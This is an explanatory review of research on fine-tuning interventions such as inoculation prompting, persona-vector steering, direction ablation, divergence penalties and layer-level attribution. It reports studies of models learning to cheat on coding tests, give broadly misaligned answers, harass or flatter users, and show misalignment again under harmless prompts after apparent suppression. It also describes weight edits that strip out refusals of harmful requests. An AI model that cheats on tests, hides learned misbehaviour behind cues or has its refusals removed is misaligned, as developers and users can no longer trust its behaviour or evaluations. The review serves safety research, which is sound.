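Suppose a judge rates the trait from 0 to 100, with T₀ = 10, T* = 90 and k = 1. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the rating from 10 to 90. If an instruction used during training already raises the rating to 70, the model has 20 points left to learn, so after fine-tuning it scores 30 without the instruction. If the instruction raises the rating to 90, the model's score without it stays at 10.

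The formula also applies to traits the developer wants. In one test, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both playful and brief. When they asked for brevity during training, the model learned most of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. In another test, the responses were empathetic and playful, and asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy. Playful responses tend to be empathetic anyway, so the instruction already produced much of the empathy the model was supposed to learn.

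They also tested the method in four more practical settings.

| Training data | Unwanted behaviour | Intended skill after inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems with solutions that pass only the visible test | Cheating on tests | More correct solutions |
| Restaurant reviews in which a mention of ambiance always goes with a high rating | Relying on that pattern | Much higher accuracy when the pattern is reversed |
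| Maths problems in which the user is always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | Slightly lower accuracy with most prompts |
| Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Harassment | Slightly more persuasive replies |

Inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings, though not with every prompt. On the coding problems, training with two of the four prompts produced models that wrote more correct solutions than the starting model, although every training example contained cheating. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned code syntax and how to follow instructions from these examples.

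As the formula predicts, prompts that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth case, none of the prompts made Qwen2-7B cheat on the coding problems before training, so Tₛ was no higher than T₀. Inoculation still worked, although the formula predicts that it should have made no difference.

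Preventative steering (Chen et al., 2025) uses a vector instead of a prompt. The developer adds αv to the activations during training and stops afterwards. Here v is a persona vector for a trait such as "evil", and α sets the strength. The formula can also describe this method, with Tₛ as the strength of the trait while the vector is active.

It also suggests why steering away from a trait during training can backfire. The steering makes Tₛ lower than T₀, so the model has to learn more of the trait to match the data, and it keeps the extra when the steering stops. This could explain why misalignment roughly doubled when Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from a misalignment direction.

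### Blocking a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a direction from the activations. If h is the vector of activations at some layer and d is a direction of length 1, the rest of the model receives

h − d(dᵀh)

which has no component along d. Whatever the earlier layers write in that direction has no effect on the output through this layer, so training gets no signal to use it. There is also no offset for the model to compensate for, as there is in steering.

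*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested a version of this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the same responses through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf reduced these differences to four directions in each of four subject areas and found that the areas largely shared them (an overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random directions).

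The directions came from the model before any harmful fine-tuning. Casademunt and colleagues, who introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, find theirs by comparing the starting model with a fine-tuned one, so a developer has to produce the misaligned model first. According to Nadaf, their method reduced misalignment tenfold.

When Nadaf blocked the shared directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. However, the model's score for the narrow behaviour, giving bad advice in the trained area, fell from 0.902 to 0.000, far more than the 5-point limit Nadaf had set in advance. This score comes from the same alignment ratings as the misalignment rate, so any change that made all the answers look more aligned would have lowered both. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether blocking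 the directions stopped bad behaviour from spreading or stopped the model from playing a bad adviser at all.

Nadaf then removed the same directions from the weight gradient instead, so that the matrices writing into the model's main stream of activations could not change along them. This had almost no effect on misalignment, which was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction, and the model learned most of the narrow behaviour. One likely reason is that the inputs to these matrices can still change. A matrix W with input z contributes dᵀWz along a removed direction d. The restriction keeps dᵀW fixed, but z can change as earlier layers learn, so the activation along d can still grow.

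A different restriction on the weights had a small effect on misalignment. Nadaf identified eight directions from the weight changes of already misaligned models and prevented a new fine-tune from writing into them. The log-probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones fell by 0.541, compared with 0.149 when random directions were blocked. The evidence for this effect is borderline (p = 0.033 when each question counts separately and 0.052 when related questions are grouped), and the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The restriction also reduced the model's ability to portray a bad character on request, from 9.31 to 3.50 on a similar log-probability measure.

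Nadaf had no success editing the weights after fine-tuning. In one attempt, subtracting the persona component from the weight change did not reduce misalignment, probably because that component made up only 0.3% of the change. In another, Nadaf removed the persona directions from the writing matrices, but adding the persona vector back to the activations restored misaligned behaviour at the same dose of the vector as in the unedited model. Nadaf tested only one way of translating activation directions into weights, and a better one might work.

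### Penalizing divergence from the starting model

A divergence penalty needs no information about the unwanted trait. A common form adds a second term to the training loss:

loss = L(data) + λ KL(fine-tuned model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence is the average amount by which the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities exceed the starting model's, over responses from the fine-tuned model. λ sets how heavily training penalises this divergence. Suppose there are two possible responses, and the data would raise the probability of one to 90%. If the starting model gave that response a probability of 50%, the divergence is about 0.37. If the starting model gave it 1%, the divergence is about 3.8. The penalty is therefore highest for behaviour that the starting model rarely showed, whether or not the developer wants that behaviour.

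*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models (2025)* shows the penalty's drawback on an algebra task with four levels. At the lowest level, the operators have their standard meaning, and the model learned the task about as well with the penalty as without it. With the penalty, it could not learn any of the three higher levels. Inoculation prompting and steering with persona vectors did not affect performance on those levels. Each score comes from a single run, but such a complete failure is unlikely to be chance.

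The ranking changed when the same study used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to reason before answering. The penalty lowered accuracy only modestly, but adding an "evil" vector stopped accuracy from improving and sometimes reduced it. An intervention that does little harm to accuracy under one training procedure may therefore do more under another.

How much the penalty interferes with learning the task probably also depends on which prompts the developer uses to calculate it. If she uses the training prompts, the penalty directly opposes what she wants the model to learn. If she uses unrelated prompts, it interferes less with the task but protects the model's behaviour only in settings that resemble those prompts.

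### Explaining a lower rate

We can check whether a model simply learned less by measuring the behaviour that the examples taught directly. On the harder algebra problems, the divergence penalty prevented learning. The intervention in Nadaf's activation experiment may also have prevented learning, since the narrow behaviour disappeared along with the broad one.

Inoculation does better on this check. Tan and colleagues trained models with the "malicious, evil" prompt on three data sets: insecure code, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), and unpopular tastes in art and music. When tested without the prompt, the models rarely gave misaligned answers but still showed the narrow behaviour. Tan and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 50 for alignment and at least 30 for coherence, so their rates are not comparable with Betley and colleagues'.

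When models were fine-tuned on insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code prevented misalignment, but a similar prompt without that mention did not.

A toy experiment gives the best evidence that a model can learn different things from the same examples. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. After training with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 answered ordinary questions in English but often in capitals. After training with a prompt about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization. When a smaller Qwen model was trained with the Spanish prompt, English answers in capitals became highly probable, while the probability of Spanish answers with normal capitalization stopped rising early. The two traits did not separate completely in GPT-4.1, which also learned less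 about capitals when the prompt asked for Spanish.

They also showed that the prompt need not name the trait. They first taught the Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as asking for Spanish, so an association from earlier training can be enough. But "You are Alice" worked much less well than asking for capitals.

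The remaining possibility is that the model has learned the unwanted behaviour but shows it only in response to a cue. Wichers and colleagues' formula is one way to check this. If the behaviour depended on the inoculation prompt, training would change it much more under that prompt than under an ordinary one, and k would be small. In their tests with GPT-4.1 mini, k was consistently close to 1. However, they tested traits such as optimism and brevity, which the model could already show on request.

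In the puzzling case of Qwen2-7B, the model seems to have learned to cheat on request. Before training, it did not cheat even when asked to. After training with inoculation, it cheated less often than a model trained without inoculation when nobody asked it to, but about as much when asked. Results varied with other models. Of the six that Wichers and colleagues tested, two became more likely to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour, while the Reddit model wrote less harassing replies when asked to be mean.

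Some cues that bring back misalignment are harder to foresee than a request for bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that a short system prompt about writing code could bring back broad misalignment in models inoculated on insecure code. The prompt is "You write insecure code" in their introduction but "You write secure code" in their results section, and neither version asks for malice outside code.

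In 2026, Dubiński and colleagues tested this more directly by training GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt and then asking the usual questions under other system prompts. The model gave misaligned answers even under some harmless prompts. This is stronger evidence than misbehaviour under the inoculation prompt would be, because that prompt explicitly asks for malice. A low rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions therefore leaves open how much harmful behaviour other prompts could elicit, although these results do not mean that inoculation merely hides everything the model would otherwise have learned.

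### Skills that depend on the answer format

Useful skills can also depend on cues. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained models to give the same answers in four formats, including plain answers and JSON, a format for structured data. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, training in one format raised accuracy in that format by 41 to 46 points but had almost no effect in the other three, so testing only those three would have missed what the model had learned.

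In some cases, the training format kept the model from learning much. Training on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, raised accuracy by 43 points in one format but by only 4 points in another, even when the test used the same format as the training.

Gan and colleagues then tried to make the skills that had not transferred do so. They identified three directions in the training gradient that were associated with the choice of format and removed them from the weight updates in two of the clearest cases, with five seeds. They had decided in advance that an improvement of 5 points would count as success. The improvements were 0.25 points (interval −2.65 to 2.65) and 1.05 points (interval 0 to 2.75). The procedure removed 6.5% of the squared size of the updates, so it did change training. As in Nadaf's experiment with the weight gradient, a direction that helped describe the behaviour was not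 useful for blocking it.

The test can also mismeasure how fine-tuning affects a skill. Gan and colleagues tested a nine-billion-parameter model on school maths problems before and after fine-tuning. With a limit of 192 tokens per answer, fine-tuning appeared to raise accuracy from 1% to 14%. With a limit of 768 tokens, which let the starting model finish its reasoning, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 24% to 14.5%. A developer measuring how much an intervention harms a skill needs to check that every model has enough tokens to finish its answers.

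### When all four runs are available

Most studies of training interventions leave out at least one of the four runs needed to calculate an interaction. In the table, "neither" normally means training on control data without the intervention. The last two rows concern an edit to the model's weights, which a developer can make with or without later fine-tuning. In those rows, therefore, "neither" means the original model and "data only" means fine-tuning without the edit.

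| Study and measure | Neither | Data only | Intervention only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wichers and colleagues, unwanted behaviour | In charts | In charts | In charts | In charts |
| Tan and colleagues, misaligned answers | Yes | Yes | Not in the main results | Yes |
| Dubiński and colleagues, answers under other prompts | Yes | Not in this comparison | Not in this comparison | Yes |
| Nadaf, misaligned answers | Starting model only | 27.7% | Narrow behaviour only | 0.0% |
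| Weight edit, refusals | 90% | 94% | 6% | 61% |
| Weight edit, answer length in tokens | 107.8 | 95.9 | 60.7 | 59.4 |

Wichers and colleagues come closest to a full test of inoculation. When they trained models on clean data, they found that inoculation caused no significant loss of performance in any setting, although it made the model trained on clean Reddit replies worse at following instructions. The same prompts greatly reduced unwanted behaviour in models trained on flawed data, so the effect of inoculation almost certainly depends on the training data. Estimating the size of this interaction would require reading the rates off the charts.

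Nadaf measured an interaction between data sets, and its sign depended on the measure. The study compared a model trained on a fixed amount of bad data spread over four subject areas with one made by adding together the weight changes from four models, each trained on one area's share. The log-probability of misaligned answers was 12.6 higher in the jointly trained model. The log-probability of aligned answers was higher by even more, so the interaction was −9.2 when measured on the misaligned log-probability minus the aligned one. Taken alone, the first result would suggest that the areas reinforced each other, and the second that they interfered.

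The last two rows of the table come from Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*. They edited the weights of five models, either to suppress refusals of harmful requests or to shorten answers, and then fine-tuned all the weights. To suppress refusals, they found a refusal direction d in the activations and replaced each matrix W that writes to the main stream of activations with

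W − a ddᵀW

where a = 1 removes the direction completely and smaller values weaken it. To shorten answers, they found a direction for brevity and changed the minus sign to a plus, which strengthens that direction.

The refusal experiment used supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data, in which roughly 0.1% of the responses were refusals. Averaged over the five models, fine-tuning raised the refusal rate from 90% to 94% without the edit and from 6% to 61% with it, so the interaction is 55 − 4 = 51 percentage points. The edit lowers the refusal rate by 84 points without later fine-tuning and by 33 points with it. The interaction is positive in every model, ranging from 39 to 75 points, and remains large on the log-odds scale. A developer who tested the data only on the unedited models would have badly underestimated how much the same data raise refusals in the edited ones.

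The brevity experiment used reinforcement learning from a model of human preferences. On average, the edit shortened answers from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens (44%) without later training and from 95.9 to 59.4 tokens (38%) with it, so most of its effect remained. The difference between these two reductions gives an average interaction of 10.6 tokens, but the interaction ranged from −1.4 tokens in one model to 30.8 in another. Glass and colleagues also tested the refusal edit with reinforcement learning and the brevity edit with supervised fine-tuning, but did not publish the runs with fine-tuning alone for those cases.

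### Does later fine-tuning reverse the edit?

After supervised fine-tuning, much of the refusal behaviour returned, although the edit itself remained almost intact. Glass and colleagues measured how far the later change in the weights, U, cancelled the edit, E, using

−⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

Here ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of the two matrices, and ‖E‖² is the sum of the squared entries of E. The fraction is 1 if fine-tuning exactly undoes the edit and 0 if it makes no progress in that direction. It was at most 0.79% in all 20 runs.

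Fine-tuning changed the weights along the refusal and brevity directions about 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but mostly in ways that did not restore the original pattern. The models must have recovered the behaviour in some other way, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. A developer who checked only whether the edit was still in the weights would therefore miss the return of the behaviour.

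Whether fine-tuning reversed the edit to SOLAR-10.7B depends on which model is used as the baseline. The refusal rate was 60% originally, 4% after the edit, and 62% after the edit and supervised fine-tuning, so Glass and colleagues describe a complete reversal. But the same fine-tuning raised the unedited model's refusal rate to 79%, so by that comparison the edit was still lowering refusals by 17 points.

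## Where in the model does the change sit, and does it work alone?

Glass and colleagues compared weights but did not discover how their edited models had begun to refuse harmful requests again. Researchers can also run the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the same prompt and compare what each layer computes. This shows where the models differ, but researchers need further experiments to learn whether a difference affects the answer and whether it would do so without the changes in other layers.

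### Splitting each layer's output

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called its state, for every token in the prompt. Each layer reads the states and adds its own output to them. If xₗ is the state entering layer l, and fₗ is the function that the layer computes, then

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, use this structure to estimate how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's response to a single prompt. They run the fine-tuned model, and at each layer they also give its current state to the same layer of the starting model. The old layer's output is the pre-training component, P. The new layer's output minus the old layer's output is the fine-tuning component, F:

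Pₗ = f_old(xₗ)

Fₗ = f_new(xₗ) − f_old(xₗ)

Adding Pₗ and Fₗ to xₗ gives exactly the state that the fine-tuned model would have passed on anyway. After the last layer, Nuti and colleagues add up each component at the final token of the prompt, where the model predicts what comes next. The Tuning Contribution, or TuCo, is

TuCo = ‖ΣF‖ / (‖ΣP‖ + ‖ΣF‖)

where ‖v‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. The ratio lies between 0 and 1, and computing it costs about as much as running the model twice. It requires no retraining, but it does require the weights of the starting model.

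As one would expect, the ratio was usually higher for chats than for web text. In eight of nine models, the probability that a randomly chosen chat scored higher than a randomly chosen piece of web text was between 0.89 and 1.00. In the ninth, Zephyr Gemma, it was only 0.63. Prompts designed to get around safety training generally lowered the ratio.

Nuti and colleagues based TuCo on a bound for the distance between the two models' final states:

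‖x_new − x_old‖ ≤ L M (1 + B)^L β/(1 − β)

Here L is the number of layers, and M is the largest output an old layer can produce. An old layer's output changes by at most B for each unit of change in its input. To find β, we calculate the ratio of the components' running totals after every layer and take the highest.

If β is zero, the final states are identical. Otherwise the bound is probably too loose to be useful, because the factor (1 + B)^L grows quickly and reaches about 4.3 billion with 32 layers and B = 1. The bound also applies to β, not to TuCo, which uses only the totals after the last layer. Nuti and colleagues had a good reason to switch from β to TuCo, because β depends on the order in which the components act. If the fine-tuning component acts alone in the first layer, β is 1 whatever the later layers do.

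### Old layers and altered states

The components add up exactly, but the sum does not separate the effects of pre-training from those of fine-tuning. Suppose a model has two layers and its state is a single number that starts at 1.

| | Starting model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 adds | 1 | 2 |
| State after layer 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Layer 2 adds | 3 × state = 6 | 4 × state = 12 |
| Final state | 8 | 15 |

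Fine-tuning has raised the final state by 7. To calculate TuCo, we follow the fine-tuned model's states. In layer 1, P is 1 and F is 1, so the state rises from 1 to 3. In layer 2, the old layer would add 3 × 3 = 9 to that state, while the fine-tuned layer adds 12, so P is 9 and F is 12 − 9 = 3. The pre-training total is 10 and the fine-tuning total is 4. Adding both to the initial 1 gives the final state of 15. TuCo is 4/14, or about 29%.

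The fine-tuning component accounts for only 4 of the 7 units that fine-tuning added. The other 3 are in the pre-training component, because the old second layer adds 9 to the altered state but added only 6 in the starting model. Those 3 units require both the old layer and the altered state. They are therefore an interaction between what the model had before and what fine-tuning changed, and the split counts all of them as pre-training. In general,

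x_new − x_old = ΣF + Σ[f_old(new state) − f_old(old state)]

Nuti and colleagues' proof of the bound contains the same second sum and uses the factor (1 + B)^L to limit it, but TuCo leaves that sum out of the fine-tuning total.

TuCo can even be zero when fine-tuning has changed the output. If the new second layer adds 3 × state − 1 instead of 4 × state, F is +1 in the first layer and −1 in the second. The total is then zero, but the final state is 11 instead of 8. This doesn't contradict the bound, because β was 1/2 after the first layer.

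### Scaling the fine-tuning component

To test whether the fine-tuning component matters, Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by a number α at every layer:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Pₗ + αFₗ

Setting α to 1 gives the fine-tuned model. The experiment tested seven values of α from 0.75 to 1.25 on nine models, with 23 sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about personality, politics, religion and similar subjects. Four-fifths of each set was used to choose α, and the rest to measure agreement with the trait or opinion. Choosing α to maximize agreement raised it by between 1.55 and 5.18 points on average, depending on the model, while choosing α to minimize agreement lowered it by between 2.80 and 25.24 points.

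On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, choosing the best α significantly improved the results on 71% of the tests. For Gemma 7B and Vicuna 13B, however, the average gains by subject area were close to zero or slightly negative. The best α could be above or below 1, so an improvement alone does not show whether fine-tuning had helped or harmed the skill.

These experiments are good evidence that the fine-tuning component influences behaviour, but they don't show that TuCo measures its share of the influence. In the two-layer example, setting α to 0 restores the starting model and lowers the final state from 15 to 8. The component totals only 4, but removing it lowers the final state by 7 because the old second layer also responds to the change in the first.

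Scaling the fine-tuning component doesn't identify which data caused an effect either. When Nuti and colleagues increased this component by a quarter in Llama 2 13B, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%. They conclude that the fine-tuning data strongly represented those beliefs. But the component contains everything fine-tuning changed, and the experiment did not vary the data. The increase could just as well come from associations the starting model already had.

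*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared another exact sum with the effects of patching in two reward models, which score responses so that a language model can learn from the scores. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final state, so we can divide it exactly among the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. Nadaf ranked the parts by their share of the score, and again by how much the score changed when each part's output was swapped between a preferred response and a rejected one. Over about 695 pairs of responses per model, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other, so a part's share of the score was not a good measure of its causal importance in these models.

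The two-layer example shows one reason for the disagreement. Layer 1 of the fine-tuned model adds only 2 to the final state directly, but removing it would lower the final state by 10, because layer 2 would then add 4 instead of 12. Nadaf also points out that when a researcher disturbs one part of a model, other parts can compensate. This evidence casts doubt on exact sums as a guide to causes, but it doesn't test TuCo directly, because it concerns the parts of a single model rather than the difference between two models.

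### Crossing early states with late layers

Part of the 3 units that TuCo attributes to fine-tuning in layer 2 also depends on layer 1. The new layer 2 adds 3 more than the old one when the state is 3, but only 2 more when the state is 2. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) measures this kind of dependence in real models.

Zhou cuts the starting model and the fine-tuned model at the same layer. The early layers produce a state, and the late layers turn it into logits. Either model's state can go into either model's late layers, which gives four combinations. This is the four-run design applied to the parts of finished models, so it needs no further training. Let Y be the logit of the token that the fine-tuned model prefers minus the logit of the token that the starting model prefers. The effect of replacing the old late layers with the new ones is

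Δ_old = Y(old state, new layers) − Y(old state, old layers)

when the state comes from the starting model, and

Δ_new = Y(new state, new layers) − Y(new state, old layers)

when it comes from the fine-tuned model. The interaction is Δ_new − Δ_old. In the two-layer example, with the final state in place of Y, the effects are 10 − 8 = 2 and 15 − 12 = 3, so the interaction is 1.

Zhou chooses the two tokens by having both models continue the same prompt, always taking the most likely token, until their choices first differ. The text before that point is the same for both models. Zhou then replaces the state of every token in that text, and the late layers recompute everything after the cut. All four combinations use the fine-tuned model's final step from states to logits, so differences in that step cannot affect the comparison.

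Zhou tested five pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen3, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen2.5 families, each consisting of a pre-trained model and its instruction-tuned version. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and Zhou cut them at about 60% of their depth. Of the 600 prompts, half were ordinary requests to an assistant, and the rest tested formatting and safety. Averaged over the five families, the new late layers raised Y by 0.759 logits after the starting model's state and by 2.439 logits after the fine-tuned model's state. The interaction is therefore

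2.439 − 0.759 = 1.680 logits

with a 95% interval from 1.603 to 1.757. It was positive in every family, ranging from 1.253 in Llama to 2.534 in Mistral.

A shift of 0.759 logits multiplies the odds of the fine-tuned model's token against the starting model's token by about 2.1, and a shift of 2.439 logits by about 11.5. In logits, the first shift is about a third of the second, so about two-thirds of the late layers' effect depends on the changes that fine-tuning made earlier in the model.

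Replacing the late layers changed the model's top choice of token about half the time after either state (48.6% and 52.9%). The new top choice nearly always matched the fine-tuned model's preferred token after the fine-tuned model's state, but did so less than half the time after the starting model's state. After the starting model's state, the late layers therefore often led to a different token, rather than just having a weaker version of the same effect.

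### A large change that works alone

On maths prompts, the late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on maths problems, worked about as well on the starting model's states as on OpenMath2's own. They raised Y by 3.430 logits after the starting model's state and by 3.275 after OpenMath2's. The interaction was −0.154, which is not distinguishable from zero. This makes OpenMath2 a clear exception to the expectation that late layers depend more on the early ones the more fine-tuning changes them.

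Zhou used 1,400 prompts, mostly unrelated to maths, to compare this model with others fine-tuned from the same starting model. The table also includes two models that Zhou trained further on code or biomedical text as controls.

| Model trained from Llama-3.1-8B | Interaction in logits |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.535 |
| Further training on code | −0.002 |
| Further training on biomedical text | +0.018 |
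| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.458 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.391 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | +1.570 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.646 |
| Tulu, after preference training | +1.732 |
| Tulu, final version | +2.202 |

The two controls had learned something, since their loss on new text from their own fields fell by nearly 5%. So further training does not always create a dependence between early and late layers. Zhou suggests that the starting model may already represent plausible answers to maths problems, so OpenMath2's late layers only need to select one, whereas following instructions requires more preparation in the early layers. This is a reasonable guess, but these models differ in their data, training methods and amount of training, and we can't tell from the table which of these differences matters.

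### The same answers with different cues

In a controlled experiment, Zhou also used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short problems in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or text with its characters reversed. Zhou requested the format in ordinary words in one version of the training data, and with a fixed invented code for each format, such as DAX, in the other. The problems, target answers and training settings were identical. After training, every model used the right format at least 99.8% of the time.

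| Model and seed | Interaction, ordinary words | Interaction, invented codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, seed 60 | +0.825 | +3.877 | +3.053 |
| Qwen3-4B, seed 61 | +0.370 | +9.874 | +9.504 |
| Qwen3-4B, seed 62 | +1.577 | +5.712 | +4.134 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, seed 60 | −4.547 | −2.453 | +2.094 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, seed 61 | −6.220 | −2.499 | +3.721 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, seed 62 | −3.817 | +2.910 | +6.727 |

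The invented codes increased the interaction in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. Zhou interprets this to mean that the starting model's early layers already represent a request for JSON in a form that the fine-tuned late layers can use. The code DAX is new to the starting model, so on this account its early layers would not represent JSON when they process it. The fine-tuned late layers would then depend on what the fine-tuned early layers have learned.

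The sign of each interaction is harder to interpret than the difference. With ordinary words, Llama's new late layers had a much larger effect when given the starting model's state than when given their own model's, and Zhou does not explain why. The size of the difference also depends on the measure. When Zhou used only the logit of the correct token, without subtracting that of a competing token, the average difference fell to 2.15 in Qwen (interval 0.06 to 5.05) but hardly changed in Llama.

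Zhou also changed the rule for choosing the competing token partway through the analysis. The original rule chose a token separately for each version of the prompt, and the two choices matched in only 2 of 468 cases. The new rule uses the same token for both versions, which makes the comparison fairer. The result without any competing token is a useful check on whether the finding depends on this choice.

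The experiment matters for attribution because it shows that training examples with the same target answers can still lead a model to split computation differently between its layers. Comparing only the target answers in the two data sets would reveal no difference.

### Are the hybrid models too unnatural?

Two of Zhou's four combinations are hybrids that nobody trained. Their late layers receive states that were absent from their training, and may respond in ways that don't reflect how either model normally works. Earlier work on patching found that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway, making part of the model appear to matter when it usually does not.

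An interaction could also arise simply because the hybrids work badly. Suppose the fine-tuned model scores its own token 4 logits above the starting model's token, so Y = 4, and the starting model scores its own token 2 logits above the fine-tuned model's, so Y = −2. If both hybrids work so badly that they score the two tokens equally, Y is zero for each. The interaction is then 4 − 0 − 0 + (−2) = 2 logits, although the fine-tuned model may not have learned any particular coordination between its early and late layers.

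In reply, Zhou checked that putting a model's own state back into it reproduced its logits exactly. This rules out a fault in the patching procedure but doesn't make the hybrids any more natural. A more relevant worry is that fine-tuning might have rotated the model's internal coordinates, so that the two models represent the same information along different directions. Zhou fitted a rotation between them on half the prompts and applied it to the other half. On that other half, the average interaction was 1.609 logits without the rotation and 1.615 with it. So a single rotation doesn't explain the interaction, though a more complicated mismatch still could.

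The interaction was positive in all five families wherever Zhou cut the models, from 40% of their depth to the last layer, although it shrank from about 1.7 logits to 0.34. It was about 1.5 logits when Zhou measured it on text that either model had written on its own, instead of where the two models first disagreed.

The choice of token had more effect. Disagreements chosen at random from later in the text gave an interaction 56% as large. When Zhou measured the logits of the same two tokens before the models had disagreed, only 3% of the interaction remained. The headline figure therefore applies only to places where the models disagree, and the average over all tokens would be much smaller.

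Another control used signed permutations, which shuffle the numbers in a vector and reverse some of their signs without changing its length. This reduced the interaction to 0.31 times its original size. So the specific content of the change matters, but perhaps a third of the interaction could come from any disturbance of that size.

OpenMath2 may be the best evidence that hybrids can work, since its late layers had their full effect on maths prompts when run on the starting model's state. However, a model that fine-tuning has changed less will also form more natural hybrids, which might explain some of the variation between the released models. This objection applies less to the controlled experiment, because the weight updates were nearly the same size in both versions.

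Measuring how unnatural the hybrid states are would help. Nadaf's software for reward models does this by recording how states normally vary and calculating how far a patched state lies outside that range. A state far outside the range is probably harmless if it has little effect, but if it has a large effect, it may have activated an unrelated mechanism. Zhou's published checks do not include this measurement.

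Zhou accepts that the hybrids do not represent models in normal use, and sensibly claims only to have measured how a late change responds to different early states when predicting the next token. A separate experiment gives some evidence that single tokens matter. When Zhou made two fine-tuned models continue maths solutions from their own preferred token instead of the starting model's, accuracy rose by 3.2 and 2.5 points. But these were ordinary fine-tuned models, not hybrids, so the experiment doesn't show how a hybrid would behave if it wrote a whole answer.

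### Readable traces of narrow training

The difference between two models' activations can also contain clues about the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran starting and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtracted the starting model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at a middle layer, then averaged the difference over all the texts at each of the first five token positions.

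Minder and colleagues then used two methods to interpret the average difference. The first inserts it into a prompt that leads the model to name what the activations represent. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The second adds the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers an ordinary request. When they did this with the same model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about tripling one's risk and buying high-growth stocks.

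To measure how informative these traces are, Minder and colleagues gave them to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. Some of the models had been trained on false facts, some on harmful advice, and one on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. With the traces and up to five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject or purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the traces did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. Detailed identification succeeded for 30% of the models with the traces and 1% without them.

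A trace that reveals the subject of the training data need not be what changes the model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues therefore tested its effect by patching. If d is the direction of the average difference, scaled to length 1, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations h_new with

h_new − d dᵀ(h_new − h_old)

The intervention sets the fine-tuned model's value along d to the starting model's value and leaves everything else unchanged. In three models trained to believe false facts, this raised the loss on the fine-tuning text, so the trace helps a model predict that text. The loss on unrelated text fell in two of the three, which suggests that the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training document concerned the same subject, so the model may have learned to predict that subject everywhere.

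In the third model, Gemma, the loss on unrelated text rose slightly, but replacing activations along other directions had a similar effect. Minder and colleagues think that fine-tuning had changed Gemma's activations so much that any such replacement would disrupt the model. This is a practical example of the problem with unnatural states. The test also measured only how well the models predicted text, so it does not show that the traces in models trained on harmful advice cause their misaligned answers.

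Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces considerably, even at one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts. With equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. One small Llama model also learned the false facts less well from the mixture. Models trained on broad collections of conversations showed little or no trace. A strong trace is therefore good evidence of narrow training, but a missing trace is not evidence that fine-tuning changed little.

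### Large changes and important parts

The layers that change most during fine-tuning may not be the ones that matter most for the task. One layer's state might change by 10 units in a direction where each unit affects the answer by 0.01, for a total effect of 0.1. Another layer's state might change by only 0.2 units in a direction where each unit affects the answer by 3, for a total effect of 0.6.

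Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared the size of internal changes with their causal importance in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned all the weights of each model on six data sets covering sentiment classification, question answering and translation. Among other things, they measured how much fine-tuning changed the way each layer distributed its attention over the tokens of a text. They also measured changes in the models' internal states and found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

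To measure importance, they used attribution patching, a fast approximation to ordinary patching. It compares the fine-tuned model's activations on an input with those on a damaged copy, for instance a film review in which a mask has replaced the words that express an opinion. For each connection between two parts of the model, the score is

|average of (gradient · change in activation)|

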